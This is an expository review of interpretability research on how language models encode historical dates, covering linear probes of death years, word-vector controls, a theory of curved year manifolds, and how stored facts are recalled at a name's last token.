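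The subtraction reduces order within centuries more than expected. After removing century membership from the activations, Barenholtz also removed the part that the word vectors predict beyond it. For Llama-2-7B, the within-century correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03, while removing random directions left it at 0.13. If the word vectors contribute only their own correlation of 0.05, the same arithmetic predicts a much smaller fall, to √(0.13² − 0.05²), or 0.12. The little order that Llama-2-7B has within centuries may therefore lie mostly in features that its activations share with the word vectors of the name. This evidence is fragile because the probe has very little to learn from without century membership, so the result could depend heavily on the fitting.

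### What the control rules out

How strongly an accurate probe supports a world model depends on a ratio:

P(accurate probe | world model) / P(accurate probe | word associations only)

If accurate probes were very unlikely without a world model, this ratio would be large and the evidence strong. But the entity vectors reach an R² of 0.80 from associations alone, so the ratio can't be far above 1 for scores near that level. Accurate decoding on new names therefore doesn't prove by itself that a language model has a world model. A ratio near 1 isn't evidence against a world model either, and Barenholtz explicitly says that language models may have one.

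The comparison favours the entity vectors because Barenholtz chose the right article for each person in advance, whereas Llama-2-7B receives only the tokens of a name and has to identify the person from them. Llama's score rises from 0.52 for its averaged token vectors to 0.78 after the model processes the name, a step that entity vectors don't need. Barenholtz therefore presents the entity vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair competitor to the language model.

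The vectors may also pick up more from their training text than the vocabulary of an era. Both the vectors and the datasets come from Wikipedia. Yamada and colleagues exclude tables and infoboxes, so the vectors aren't trained on the box that lists a person's dates. But the words around a link can include years, and Wikipedia has articles on individual years that list notable deaths. If the article on 1321 links to Dante, training adjusts Dante's vector to better predict that article. The vector could then contain something close to the death year itself. Wikipedia2Vec's *Pretrained Embeddings* include a version from the same month trained without the links between articles. Running the year probe on it would show how much those links contribute.

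However, 300 fixed numbers learned from one encyclopedia are a weak summary of what text reveals about a person. Language models learn from far more text, so they could have much richer associations of the same kind. The control therefore sets only a lower bound on how much of the date associations can capture.

Llama-2-7B was also the largest model Barenholtz tested. Restricting the comparison to people with an entity vector raised its score from 0.78 to 0.82. If Llama-2-70B gained in proportion, its published 0.835 would become about 0.86, and its typical error would be about a sixth smaller than the entity vectors'. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the near-tie may not hold for Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results.

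The control did not cover artworks or headlines. Artworks are the more important gap, because spelling explains little of the Llama-2 probes' success on them. Word vectors might explain more, since the text includes the creator's name and a musician's name tends to appear near the names of contemporaries. Headlines have no Wikipedia articles of their own, so only the averaged version of the control could be run on them.

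A search in early December 2026 found no published reply to Barenholtz. Garg's spelling baseline is the closest thing to a second control on the same dates.

The entity vectors are also relevant to the choice between the timeline and lookup readings, because they combine a lookup table with a shared year direction. The table has a separate entry for each person, but the same weighted sum can be used to estimate a date from any entry. Calling the table's contents "statistics" describes where the information came from, but doesn't settle whether the vectors arrange people in order of time.

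Barenholtz suggests separating a model's knowledge of dates from the vocabulary around a name by testing items for which the two conflict. Theodor Mommsen, for example, died in 1903 but wrote about ancient Rome, so many of the words near his name relate to antiquity. A probe that relied on vocabulary alone should tend to date such scholars too early. An invented person, such as a soldier described in the prompt as having fought at Waterloo, would be an even harder test. No static table would have an entry for him, and a language model could date him only by combining the name with the rest of the prompt.

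Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, which reconstructs activations from known features, including static fastText vectors, rather than predicting features from activations. This lets them measure what each feature adds to the others, and they found that grammar and word identity contribute independently. For dates, one would reconstruct the activations from a person's entity vector, then check whether adding the death year improves the result. An improvement would show that the activations vary with the year in a way that the entity vector doesn't capture linearly.

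## Why years form an ordered curve in activation space

Barenholtz's control showed that word associations alone can produce a year direction, but it did not explain why the years are in order. A table of word vectors could hold an unrelated pattern for every decade. Karkada and colleagues derive the order from the fact that years closer together in time appear together more often in text. They predict from this that written years such as 1776 lie along a curve in the space of word vectors. The curve bends through many dimensions, but a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates can still recover the date. The proofs cover only static embeddings, so the evidence for language models comes from comparing the predicted curve with real activations.

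### From word counts to waves

The derivation starts from a table M with a row and a column for every word. Each cell compares how often words i and j occur near each other, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

For two words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M is (2 − 1)/1.5, or 0.67. That is close to the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. In general, M is close to the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often chance predicts they would.

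Karkada and colleagues assume that, for two years, the value in M depends only on the gap between them. The pair 1750 and 1760 then has the same value as the pair 1950 and 1960. In English Wikipedia the value falls with the gap Δx roughly as

C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/σ)

apart from a constant shift. Here σ is the gap at which the curve has fallen to 37% of its starting height.

A static embedding such as Word2Vec learns word vectors whose dot products approximate the entries of M. Each vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, so the dot products can't reproduce M exactly, and the best approximation uses M's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that multiplication by M only stretches or shrinks, and the leading eigenvectors are the ones M stretches most.

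For years, these patterns are waves. Multiplying a pattern by M replaces each year's value with a weighted sum over all years, in which nearby years count most. Take the pattern sin(kx), where x is a year's position in time and k sets how fast the wave oscillates. The two neighbours at a distance Δ before and after x together contribute

sin(k(x − Δ)) + sin(k(x + Δ)) = 2 cos(kΔ) · sin(kx)

This is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on x. Adding up all the gaps, each weighted by exp(−Δ/σ), multiplies the wave by 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). The number is large for slow waves and small for fast ones, whose ups and downs cancel among the neighbours. Since the products of the vectors have to reproduce M, each wave enters the vectors with the square root of this number as its amplitude:

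aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

A year's coordinates are therefore a slow wave, then a faster and weaker one, and so on.

This calculation ignores the ends of the timeline, where a year has neighbours on only one side. The cycle of months has no ends, because December leads back to January. Each wave therefore completes a whole number of cycles around the calendar, and the two slowest waves put the months on a circle. For an open timeline from x = −1 to x = 1, Karkada and colleagues prove that sine and cosine waves alternate and that only certain values of k are possible. In the limit of many closely spaced years, these values satisfy tan k = −σk for the sine waves and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosine waves.

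Suppose the years run from 1700 to 2020 and σ is 160 years, an illustrative value. Half the range counts as one unit, so σ = 1, and the first three values of k are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91. The formulas give these coordinates:

| Year | Slowest wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −0.73 | −0.54 | 0.38 |
| 1780 | −0.69 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1860 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 1940 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
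| 2020 | 0.73 | −0.54 | −0.38 |

The slowest wave accounts for 45% of the variation among the year vectors, the second for 20% and the third for 9%. Plotted on the first two coordinates, the years form an arch that rises from 1700, peaks in 1860 and falls towards 2020. The third coordinate bends the arch out of the plane, and faster waves add smaller and smaller ripples.

One measure of the bending is tortuosity, the length of the curve divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. It is 1 for a straight timeline and about 2 for the path joining the five points in the table, using only their first two coordinates. Gupta and Shenk draw a smooth curve through the average activations for ten time horizons, from one day to 500 years, and compute its tortuosity. With real activations, noise in the averages also lengthens the path, so a tortuosity above 1 doesn't prove that the timeline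 is curved.

The ripples also affect distances. With the exponential formula, two year vectors of length 1 that are Δ years apart are separated by a distance of √(2 − 2exp(−Δ/σ)). In the example, this distance is 0.11 for a gap of one year and 0.22 for a gap of four. Quadrupling the gap only doubles the distance because the curve keeps turning, whereas on a straight line the distance would quadruple too.

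### Why a straight readout still works

A linear probe gives each coordinate a fixed weight, which stays the same everywhere on the curve. Each coordinate is a wave in the year x, so the probe can recover the year only if some weighted sum of these waves comes close to the straight line f(x) = x.

On a loop, the best such sum is the Fourier series of f(x) = x. The n-th frequency contributes 6/(π²n²) of the variance, all from its sine wave. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the points are dense, a probe using the R lowest frequencies leaves at most 6/(π²R) of the variance unexplained.

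| Frequencies used | Variance captured | Guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 2 | 76% | 70% |
| 3 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 94% | 94% |

The approximation improves slowly because a wave that completes whole cycles ends at the value where it began, while a timeline ends far from its start. It takes many fast waves to approximate the jump from the last year back to the first.

An open timeline has no such jump. If σ is very large compared with the range, the slowest wave approaches half a wave, sin(πx/2), which rises from one end to the other. This wave captures 96/π⁴, or about 98.6%, of the variance of f(x) = x. The share falls as σ shrinks, to 95% when σ is half the range, as in the example, and 85% when σ is an eighth of it. As σ approaches zero, the slowest wave becomes a whole wave and the share drops to 61%, the same as for the loop.

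For the five years in the example, the best weighted sums give these predictions:

| True year | From the slowest wave | From the slowest and third waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1755 | 1731 |
| 1780 | 1761 | 1777 |
| 1860 | 1860 | 1860 |
| 1940 | 1959 | 1943 |
| 2020 | 1965 | 1989 |

Over the whole range, the typical error is about 20 years with the slowest wave alone and under 9 years with both (R² = 0.99). The second wave bends the years into an arch, but it doesn't help reduce the error because it has the same value at equal distances before and after 1860, so it can't be used to distinguish earlier years from later ones.

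The largest errors are at the ends, where the slowest wave flattens and even turns back slightly, so the predictions for 1700 and 2020 fall too close to the middle. This is one way a curved timeline could have contributed to the failure of Barenholtz's probes on the earliest and latest eras.

These figures are for vectors without noise. The faster waves have small amplitudes, and a ridge penalty shrinks the weights most along directions with little variation. In practice, a year probe will therefore mostly use the slow waves and miss some of the correction the fast ones could provide.

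Gurnee and Tegmark observed a gap between rank correlation and R² in probes that used few principal components. Curvature can also create such a gap, but half a wave, from peak to trough, puts all the years in perfect order and still has an R² of 0.986, so the gap it creates is far too small to explain much of what they saw.

### Checks on Wikipedia and on a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles (2.72 billion words) and used the counts to build vectors for the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as a pair if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. The principal components of the year vectors are close to the predicted waves in both frequency and relative size. The theory usually gets the absolute sizes wrong because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table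 has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

The curve for the real years has small kinks at the First and Second World Wars. The theory assumes that only the gap between two dates matters, which isn't true of the war years because so many articles discuss them. The kinks are useful evidence for the theory because they appear where this assumption fails.

They also tested the readout on the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted an unpenalised probe on 60 random years and tested it on the rest. The training error fell at roughly the predicted rate as they gave the probe more principal components. At 60 components, the probe had as many weights as training years and fitted those years almost perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed this spike.

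When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, processed the words "In the year" followed by a year, the leading components of its last-token activations again formed an open, curved band with the years in order. This is an important check because Gemma learns to predict the next token instead of factoring a co-occurrence table, and its activations can depend on context. The same experiments with months show the effect of context. The activation for "May", which is also a verb, lies off the circle of months at every layer when the word appears alone, but moves into place over successive layers when "The month of the year is" comes before it.

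In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found a similar curve in GPT-2 small. They took layer 7 activations for the years 1900 to 1999, used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part related to years, and scaled every vector to length 1. To measure the order without assuming a straight line, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distances along these links from 1900. The rank correlation between these distances and calendar order was above 0.99. This ordering used no labels except to choose the starting point, so it can't have come from a probe.

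They also suggest why a curve could be useful to a model. If years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum could compute the year and little else. On a curve, weighted sums can also compute functions such as the square of the year and, with enough dimensions, a function that is high only in the 1940s. Later layers apply weighted sums to their inputs, so a curve makes more functions of the year easy for them to compute. This explanation is compatible with the one based on word counts, since word statistics could give rise to the curve and training could keep it because it is useful. Neither study tests how much each explanation contributes.

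### Deleting the evidence about months

The arrangement does not depend only on how often the dates themselves occur together, at least for months. Karkada and colleagues set the count for every pair of months to what chance predicts, which removed the table's information on which months go together. They then built vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest of the table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order.

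The order survives because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To describe this, the theory gives every word i a centre tᵢ in time and lets its frequency rise and fall around it:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g peaks at zero. The rate at which two words occur together, averaged over all times t, depends only on the gap between their centres. The assumption about years therefore follows from a hidden time variable that affects many words at once.

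The deletion hardly affects the result when the vocabulary has enough seasonal words, because the leading eigenvalues of M grow in proportion to the number of those words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 cells. Ten suitable words were enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore it, as expected for words with no season.

Vector length also matters. Vectors as long as the vocabulary could reproduce the table exactly, including the deleted cells. Shorter vectors have to keep the patterns that many words share, and those patterns fill in the missing information.

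### From written years to names

The evidence is strongest for written years. Each year is a single common word in the Wikipedia experiment, the years are evenly spaced, and the theory predicts the shape of the curve in detail. The month experiment gives a reason to expect something similar for names. "Robespierre" should occur near "guillotine" and "1793", so the name is associated with a period of history just as "ski" is associated with a season. But nobody deleted the written years from the table to see whether names and events would restore the order of the years.

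Names also break several assumptions of the theory. For example, they are unevenly spread over time. Karkada and colleagues have no formula for unevenly spaced items, but they expect the leading components to still vary slowly. They confirmed this for the 48 contiguous US states, which are irregularly spaced.

A more serious complication is that a name carries more information than a date. In an extended version of the theory, each word has a season and yes-or-no attributes such as gender. If time and attributes affect the counts independently, their effects add in the logarithm of the counts, and the model represents them in directions at right angles to each other. A probe could then read the date without interference from the attributes. This independence is clearly false for historical figures. Film directors lived in the last century and a half, while pharaohs lived much earlier, so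 the directions for occupation and date won't be at right angles.

The entity vectors described earlier place people in time almost as well as Llama-2-7B does, which shows that word associations arrange names by time to some degree. Modell's later study of release dates also fits the theory. It found that a weighted sum could predict several smooth functions of the date, as expected if a title's date appears as a series of waves. But the study didn't compare these functions with the predicted frequencies. The order is therefore well supported for names, though the exact shape of the curve remains an inference.

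### How many dimensions hold the date

Two or three coordinates are enough to read the year from a clean curve. Probes on real names need more, and the number depends heavily on the choice of coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on principal components kept getting more accurate as components were added, well beyond the first few, and Heinzerling and Inui put the number needed at 50 to 100. The first several components mainly separate types of item, so the later ones must encode the date along with language, fame and everything else that distinguishes one name from another.

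Partial least squares (PLS) chooses its directions with the target in view. Let X be the table of activations and y the column of years, each with its average subtracted. The first PLS direction is the unit vector w for which the scores Xw have the largest covariance with y:

w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

PLS then removes from X the part that these scores account for and repeats the search on what remains. After k rounds, it predicts the year from the k sets of scores.

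Suppose an activation has only two values. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the date, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and follows the date perfectly. The first principal component is essentially the first value, because it varies more. PLS gives that value no weight because its covariance with the date is zero, so it finds the right direction in one step.

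Heinzerling and Inui applied PLS to 1,000 well-known entities for each property, with the activation taken about 30% of the way through the model. The seven directions mentioned earlier for birth years in Llama-2-13B gave the best score, but most of the accuracy came from fewer:

| Date and model | Best R² | Components for the best R² | For 95% of it | For 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
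| Birth year, Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Birth year, Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Birth year, Falcon 7B | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Death year, Llama-2-13B | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Death year, Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Death year, Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Death year, Falcon 7B | 0.61 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two to six PLS components are enough for 95% of the best score. This is much closer to the handful of slow waves in the theory than 50 to 100 principal components, but the agreement could be accidental, because the number of PLS components doesn't measure the curve's dimension.

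Suppose the large value in the two-value example instead has a correlation of 0.1 with the date. Its covariance with the date then equals that of the perfectly correlated value, since 10 × 0.1 = 1 × 1. The first PLS direction mixes the two values equally, and PLS needs a second component to correct the mixture, even though one value alone predicts the date exactly. Additional components can therefore reflect unrelated variation that PLS has to cancel. However many components PLS uses, its final prediction is still one weighted sum of the activation values, so it gives one year direction.

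Heinzerling and Inui qualify the term "low-dimensional" because activations in these models, though they have thousands of values, may fill far fewer dimensions. Estimates for other language models range from about 10 to 70. If Llama-2-7B were near the lower end, finding the date in ten dimensions would not be surprising.

### Uneven spacing around the present

Experiments over a longer range of years suggest that years further in the past lie closer together on the curve than recent ones. If co-occurrence depended only on the gap between years, a decade in the seventeenth century would take up about as much of the curve as a recent decade, except near the ends.

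*The Other Mind* asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million pairs per model. It then compared three formulas for the distance between years i and j:

- the difference between their logarithms, |log i − log j|;
- the number of digits one has to change to turn one year into the other;
- a logarithmic distance measured from 2025, which is the difference between log|2025 − i| and log|2025 − j| if both years are on the same side of 2025, and the sum if they are on opposite sides.

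The plain logarithm spaces years almost as evenly as the calendar here, since a year around 1525 takes up only 1.7 times as much of the scale as one around 2524. The logarithm of the distance from 2025 spaces them much less evenly, with the decade from 2005 to 2015 taking up about 29 times as much of the scale as the decade from 1605 to 1615.

The formula centred on 2025 fitted best in six of the twelve models. For Llama 3.1 70B, its R² was 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the plain logarithm and 0.44 for digit changes. For GPT-4o, the values were 0.54, 0.45 and 0.40. One of the other two formulas fitted better in four other models, and none of the three explained anything in the two smallest Llama models. When the prompt asked about numbers instead of years, the plain logarithm usually fitted best. The advantage of a reference date therefore depends on the model treating the digits as a year.

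The evidence for this particular formula is moderate at best. It also implies, oddly, that 2015 is farther from 2035 than from 1525, because it adds the two logarithms for years on opposite sides of 2025. A formula with the same compression but without this jump might fit better. A separate estimate, based on where neighbouring years seemed least similar, put the reference date at 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

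A model could produce these ratings without spacing its activations in the same way, so *The Other Mind* also fitted linear probes to the activations during the rating task. In the Qwen models, the plain logarithmic distance was easiest to decode in early layers, and the distance centred on 2025 was easiest to decode in later ones. In the larger Llama models, both were about equally decodable by the last layers. Because the prompt contains both years, these activations show how the models compare two dates, which isn't quite the same as where each date lies in activation space.

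The training text is a likely source of the compression. In three embedding models, the distances between year vectors also fitted the formula centred on 2025 fairly well, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.64, although digit changes fitted slightly better in one of them. People write a great deal about recent years and distinguish them finely, but they write little about 2350, so the text contains little that would separate its vector from that of 2360. The compression departs from the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, but it does not contradict their measurements, which cover a shorter period ending in 2020.

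Where years are crowded together, the same amount of noise in an activation produces a larger error in the probe's predicted year. We would therefore expect larger errors for the distant past even if every name were equally well known. As explained earlier, a ridge probe fitted to labelled years can't reveal the crowding itself.

It is better to compare several possible shapes directly, as *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) does for days of the year, durations and frequencies. For each candidate shape, such as a line, a circle or separate clusters, it calculates how far apart the labels should be, then looks for a three-dimensional projection of the activations that reproduces those distances. The shape with the smallest remaining mismatch fits best. The same method could compare an evenly spaced timeline of death years with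 a compressed one.

### Digits, tokens and languages

How a model splits a year into tokens also affects the curve. Gemma 2 2B reads each digit separately, and Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. The activations thus combine a slow curve through time with a pattern that repeats with the digits. *The Other Mind* supports this, as a distance formula based on digit changes was successful there.

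A probe for written years can partly rely on the digits, since a year is a weighted sum of its thousands, hundreds, tens and units digits. A probe on names like Cleopatra can't do this because the names contain no digits. This is another reason to test results from written years on names before assuming they hold there.

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of tokens and geometry across English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They built 15,000 questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, with dates in several formats and calendars. To measure how badly a tokenizer breaks up a date, they combined signs of damage such as split years and lost separators into a score from 0 to 1. With Gemma 3, the English date "October 10, 2034" scores 0.53. The Hausa version, "Oktoba 10, 2034", scores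 0.78 because the name of the month also breaks into three pieces.

To study the geometry, they averaged each model's activations for the years 1990 to 2024 over three date formats and measured how well a linear probe recovered the year, then did the same for months and days. Across models, the overall R² of these probes correlated with accuracy on the questions at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only at 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. The correlations were generally strongest for the year. By contrast, the correlation between how much dates were broken up and accuracy on date arithmetic was strong in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89) but weak in English (−0.17).

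A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same pattern. In the three languages with plenty of training text, the probes' R² predicted correct answers and token damage hardly did. In Arabic and Hausa, token damage was the stronger predictor. A plausible explanation is that a model must reassemble the pieces of a date before it can place the year on its timeline, and that it learns to reassemble them by seeing many dates in the same language and format.

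The result is a correlation, as Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, and models with a cleaner year axis may simply be better in other ways. Two languages also provide limited evidence about languages with little training text. The data cover only 35 years, a range over which even a strongly curved timeline looks nearly straight, so a high R² here is weak evidence about the shape of the curve over centuries.

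## How a name's date is recalled, and why obscure names are dated badly

Language models also split names into pieces. GPT-2, for example, splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into Piet-ro-Men-nea. Before a probe at the last piece can read anything about Mennea, the model has to combine the pieces and add what its weights store about him. The weights can only store what the training text contained, so a probe should do worse on people few texts mention.

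### From pieces to stored facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) found that the model retrieves stored facts at the last token of a name, the same position that year probes read. The experiment disturbed the name's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored single activations. The activations most able to bring the answer back were at the name's last token. Rewriting a fact in the MLP weights also worked best at that token, in the middle layers.

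Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the name to the answer. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 incomplete sentences each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right answer is "Apple". When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The facts about a subject therefore gather first at its last token, and attention later carries the relevant one to the end of the sentence.

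To see what information had gathered at the last subject token, they took the 50 vocabulary items that scored highest for its activation and measured what share appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J when they used the average of the subject's input embeddings instead. They then switched off the MLPs or the attention for ten layers at a time and found that the early MLPs were the main source of the increase.

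This measure counts associated words, which may not be facts. GPT-J's list for the Chromecast includes "2016", although Google launched the device in 2013. Similarly, some of what the MLPs add to a person's name may be the vocabulary of a period, as in Barenholtz's static vectors, rather than an exact date.

The arithmetic of an MLP shows how stored facts could end up on a year direction. Its output is a sum over its neurons, m = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activity of neuron j and vⱼ is the vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. If w is the year direction, the output changes the probe's prediction by

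w·m = Σⱼ aⱼ(w·vⱼ)

Suppose the prediction for "Dante Alighieri" is 1480 before some layer, and one neuron in that layer responds to his name and almost no others. If the neuron's activity is 2 and w·vⱼ is −80, it moves the prediction to 1320, one year before Dante's death. The same vector vⱼ can also add "poet" and "Florence" along other directions. In practice, a fact is probably spread over many neurons, because models represent far more features than they have neurons, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) notes.

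This is one way a lookup and a timeline could coexist, because the stored fact is about Dante alone but lies along a shared coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the components that build the model's representations of time to be similar or identical to those that recall facts, but they did not test this.

Some stored facts can't be read with a weighted sum. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximated the model's step from a subject to an answer with a linear map. This worked for most relations, but not for companies and their chief executives. GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly, yet no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. A large probe error for a name therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the date.

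### What later work has revised

The 2025 review *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* still describes MLPs as the main place where models add information about a subject. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 have revised parts of this account.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall depends mainly on the early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but more on early attention in models based on Qwen. When the subject was a single token, the following token became more important in every model, perhaps because one token leaves too little room to gather facts. A probe on a bare one-token name could miss those facts. This should have little effect on the death-year scores, because only 3% of the names are a single token in Pythia's vocabulary.

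The context can also change the activation at a name's last token. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a year in the prompt, such as who is president. In four open-weight models, the year affected the answer by two routes. It changed the activation at the subject's last token to fit that year, and information about the year also reached the final position directly. For most questions, both routes contributed and their effects added up. If a name follows a written year, a year probe on the name may therefore partly detect the year from the prompt rather than a date stored with the person.

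Diffusion language models also keep facts at the subject, though they fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right and let attention run in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in one such model, the information needed for an answer stayed at the subject's tokens from about layer 1 to layer 24, then moved to the masked position within about four layers.

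### What the layers add to a death-year probe

Barenholtz's scores can be used to separate the information in the pieces of a name from what the layers add. The typical errors are again based on an assumed standard deviation of 450 years for the death years.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-2.8B: R² | Typical error | Llama-2-7B: R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token at layer 0 | 0.34 | 366 years | 0.31 | 374 years |
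| Average of all the name's input embeddings | 0.52 | 312 years | 0.52 | 312 years |
| Last token at the selected layer | 0.70 | 246 years | 0.78 | 211 years |

The input embeddings of Llama-2-7B and Pythia contain the same amount of information about when a person lived, so Llama's whole advantage comes from later processing, which adds 0.26 to R² in Llama and 0.18 in Pythia. This is consistent with Llama's layers storing facts about more people, but they could also just be better at interpreting names.

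For places, the last token at layer 0 is almost as good as the average of all tokens (0.49 against 0.53 for latitude in Llama-2-7B), possibly because the end of a place name can reveal the local language. For people, the earlier tokens matter much more, probably because they include first names, titles and words such as "of".

Recall doesn't account for all of the rise from 0.52 to 0.78. Averaging discards token order, so the average can't fully represent a pattern such as a first name followed by "of" and a place. Garg's predictors, which used only spelling, reached 0.60. So at most about 0.18 of Llama-2-7B's score requires information beyond the name's text, and a better text-based predictor would lower that figure.

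The lookup reading explains this stage well, including the jump after layer 0 and the benefit of larger models and more training text. It also predicts that accuracy will vary by name, depending on what the model has stored. But even a model with a perfect timeline would have to store each person's position on it, so poor dates for obscure people are not evidence against a timeline.

### The guess for a name without a stored date

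If the model has stored nothing about a person, the probe can still use the name's language, any title in it, and when such names were in fashion. These cues usually narrow the date only to a range of centuries. A probe that minimises squared error will then guess near the middle of that range, so its guesses for people from early or late periods tend to be closer to the overall average than their true dates are.

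A probe that also has to date famous people makes this worse. Let r be the date the model recalls and c the average date for people with names of that style. Count both in years after the average death year, here taken as 1400, and set r to zero if the model recalls nothing. The probe is

ŷ = 1400 + a·r + b·c

Suppose the model recalls the exact date for two-thirds of people and nothing for the rest, and that this has nothing to do with when they lived or what they were called. Suppose also that name style explains 60% of the variation in death years, which is Garg's figure for spelling. Least squares then requires

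a + 0.6b = 1 and ⅔a + b = 1

so a = 2/3 and b = 5/9. The cue gets little more than half its proper weight because, for most of the training names, the recalled date makes it redundant.

Now take an invented clergyman, Thomas Harwood, who died in 1850, and suppose that people with names like his died in 1650 on average.

| Thomas Harwood | r | c | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 450 | 250 | 1400 + 300 + 139 = 1839 | 11 years |
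| Obscure | 0 | 250 | 1400 + 0 + 139 = 1539 | 311 years |

A probe fitted only on obscure names would predict 1650, still 200 years too early. The shared probe gives the cue too little weight, which makes its prediction another 111 years too early. A ridge penalty can pull the prediction further towards 1400, especially if few people share the naming fashion, because the fashion then adds little variation to the training activations.

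I chose the two-thirds share to give an R² of 0.78, the value for Llama-2-7B. I didn't fit the median error to the data. If the errors in each group follow a bell curve, the median is about 107 years, much closer to the measured 95 than the 140 that a single bell curve gives. A mixture of well-dated and badly dated people could therefore explain the minority of very large errors noted earlier.

Dividing names into recalled and not recalled is too simple, though. With that division, a nonlinear probe could give the cue its full weight whenever r is zero, and would score 0.87 in this example. But on Llama-2-7B, Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe did slightly worse than their linear one. Probably either recall is a matter of degree, or the layers combine recalled facts and name cues into one estimate before the probe reads it.

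If this explanation is right, probes should date obscure people from recent centuries too early and obscure people from antiquity too late. These errors should be larger than those for famous people of the same period.

### People with and without an entity vector

A search in early December 2026 found no study that breaks down a year probe's errors by how well known the people are. The nearest thing is Barenholtz's comparison of people with and without a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector. He fitted each probe on all the training names, then scored it separately on 4,710 test names with a vector and 2,606 without. The death years have a standard deviation of 482 years in the first group and 396 in the second, which gives these typical errors:

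| Input to the probe | R² with vector | R² without | Typical error with vector | Typical error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.40 | 330 years | 307 years |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.61 | 0.47 | 301 years | 288 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 250 years | 250 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 204 years | 224 years |

Most of the fall in R² comes from the narrower range of dates, so it isn't clear evidence that obscure people are harder to date. If Llama-2-7B's typical error had stayed at 204 years, R² would still have fallen from 0.82 to 0.73. Only the remaining fall, from 0.73 to 0.68, reflects larger errors. Pythia's typical error doesn't change.

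Comparing the language models with the word vectors still suggests weaker recall for people without an entity vector. Averaged word vectors contain nothing about the particular person beyond the words of the name, and their errors are slightly smaller for this group, as one might expect with a narrower range. Llama-2-7B's errors are larger for this group, and rise from 62% to 73% of the size of GloVe's. Processing the name therefore helps less where there is probably less to recall, but it still helps.

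Having an entity vector is only a rough proxy for fame. Someone may lack one because they had too few links, or because their English article didn't exist when Wikipedia2Vec's training text was collected in April 2018. The group with vectors also includes both Cleopatra and people who barely had enough links. Comparing the best-known tenth with the least-known tenth could show a much larger difference.

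### The parallel with places

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured how probe errors for places depend on the training text. They fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude on Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. They then counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, Pythia's training text, and found 15 million matches. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries that were named more often, but the correlation was mild, and it was not statistically significant in the smallest model.

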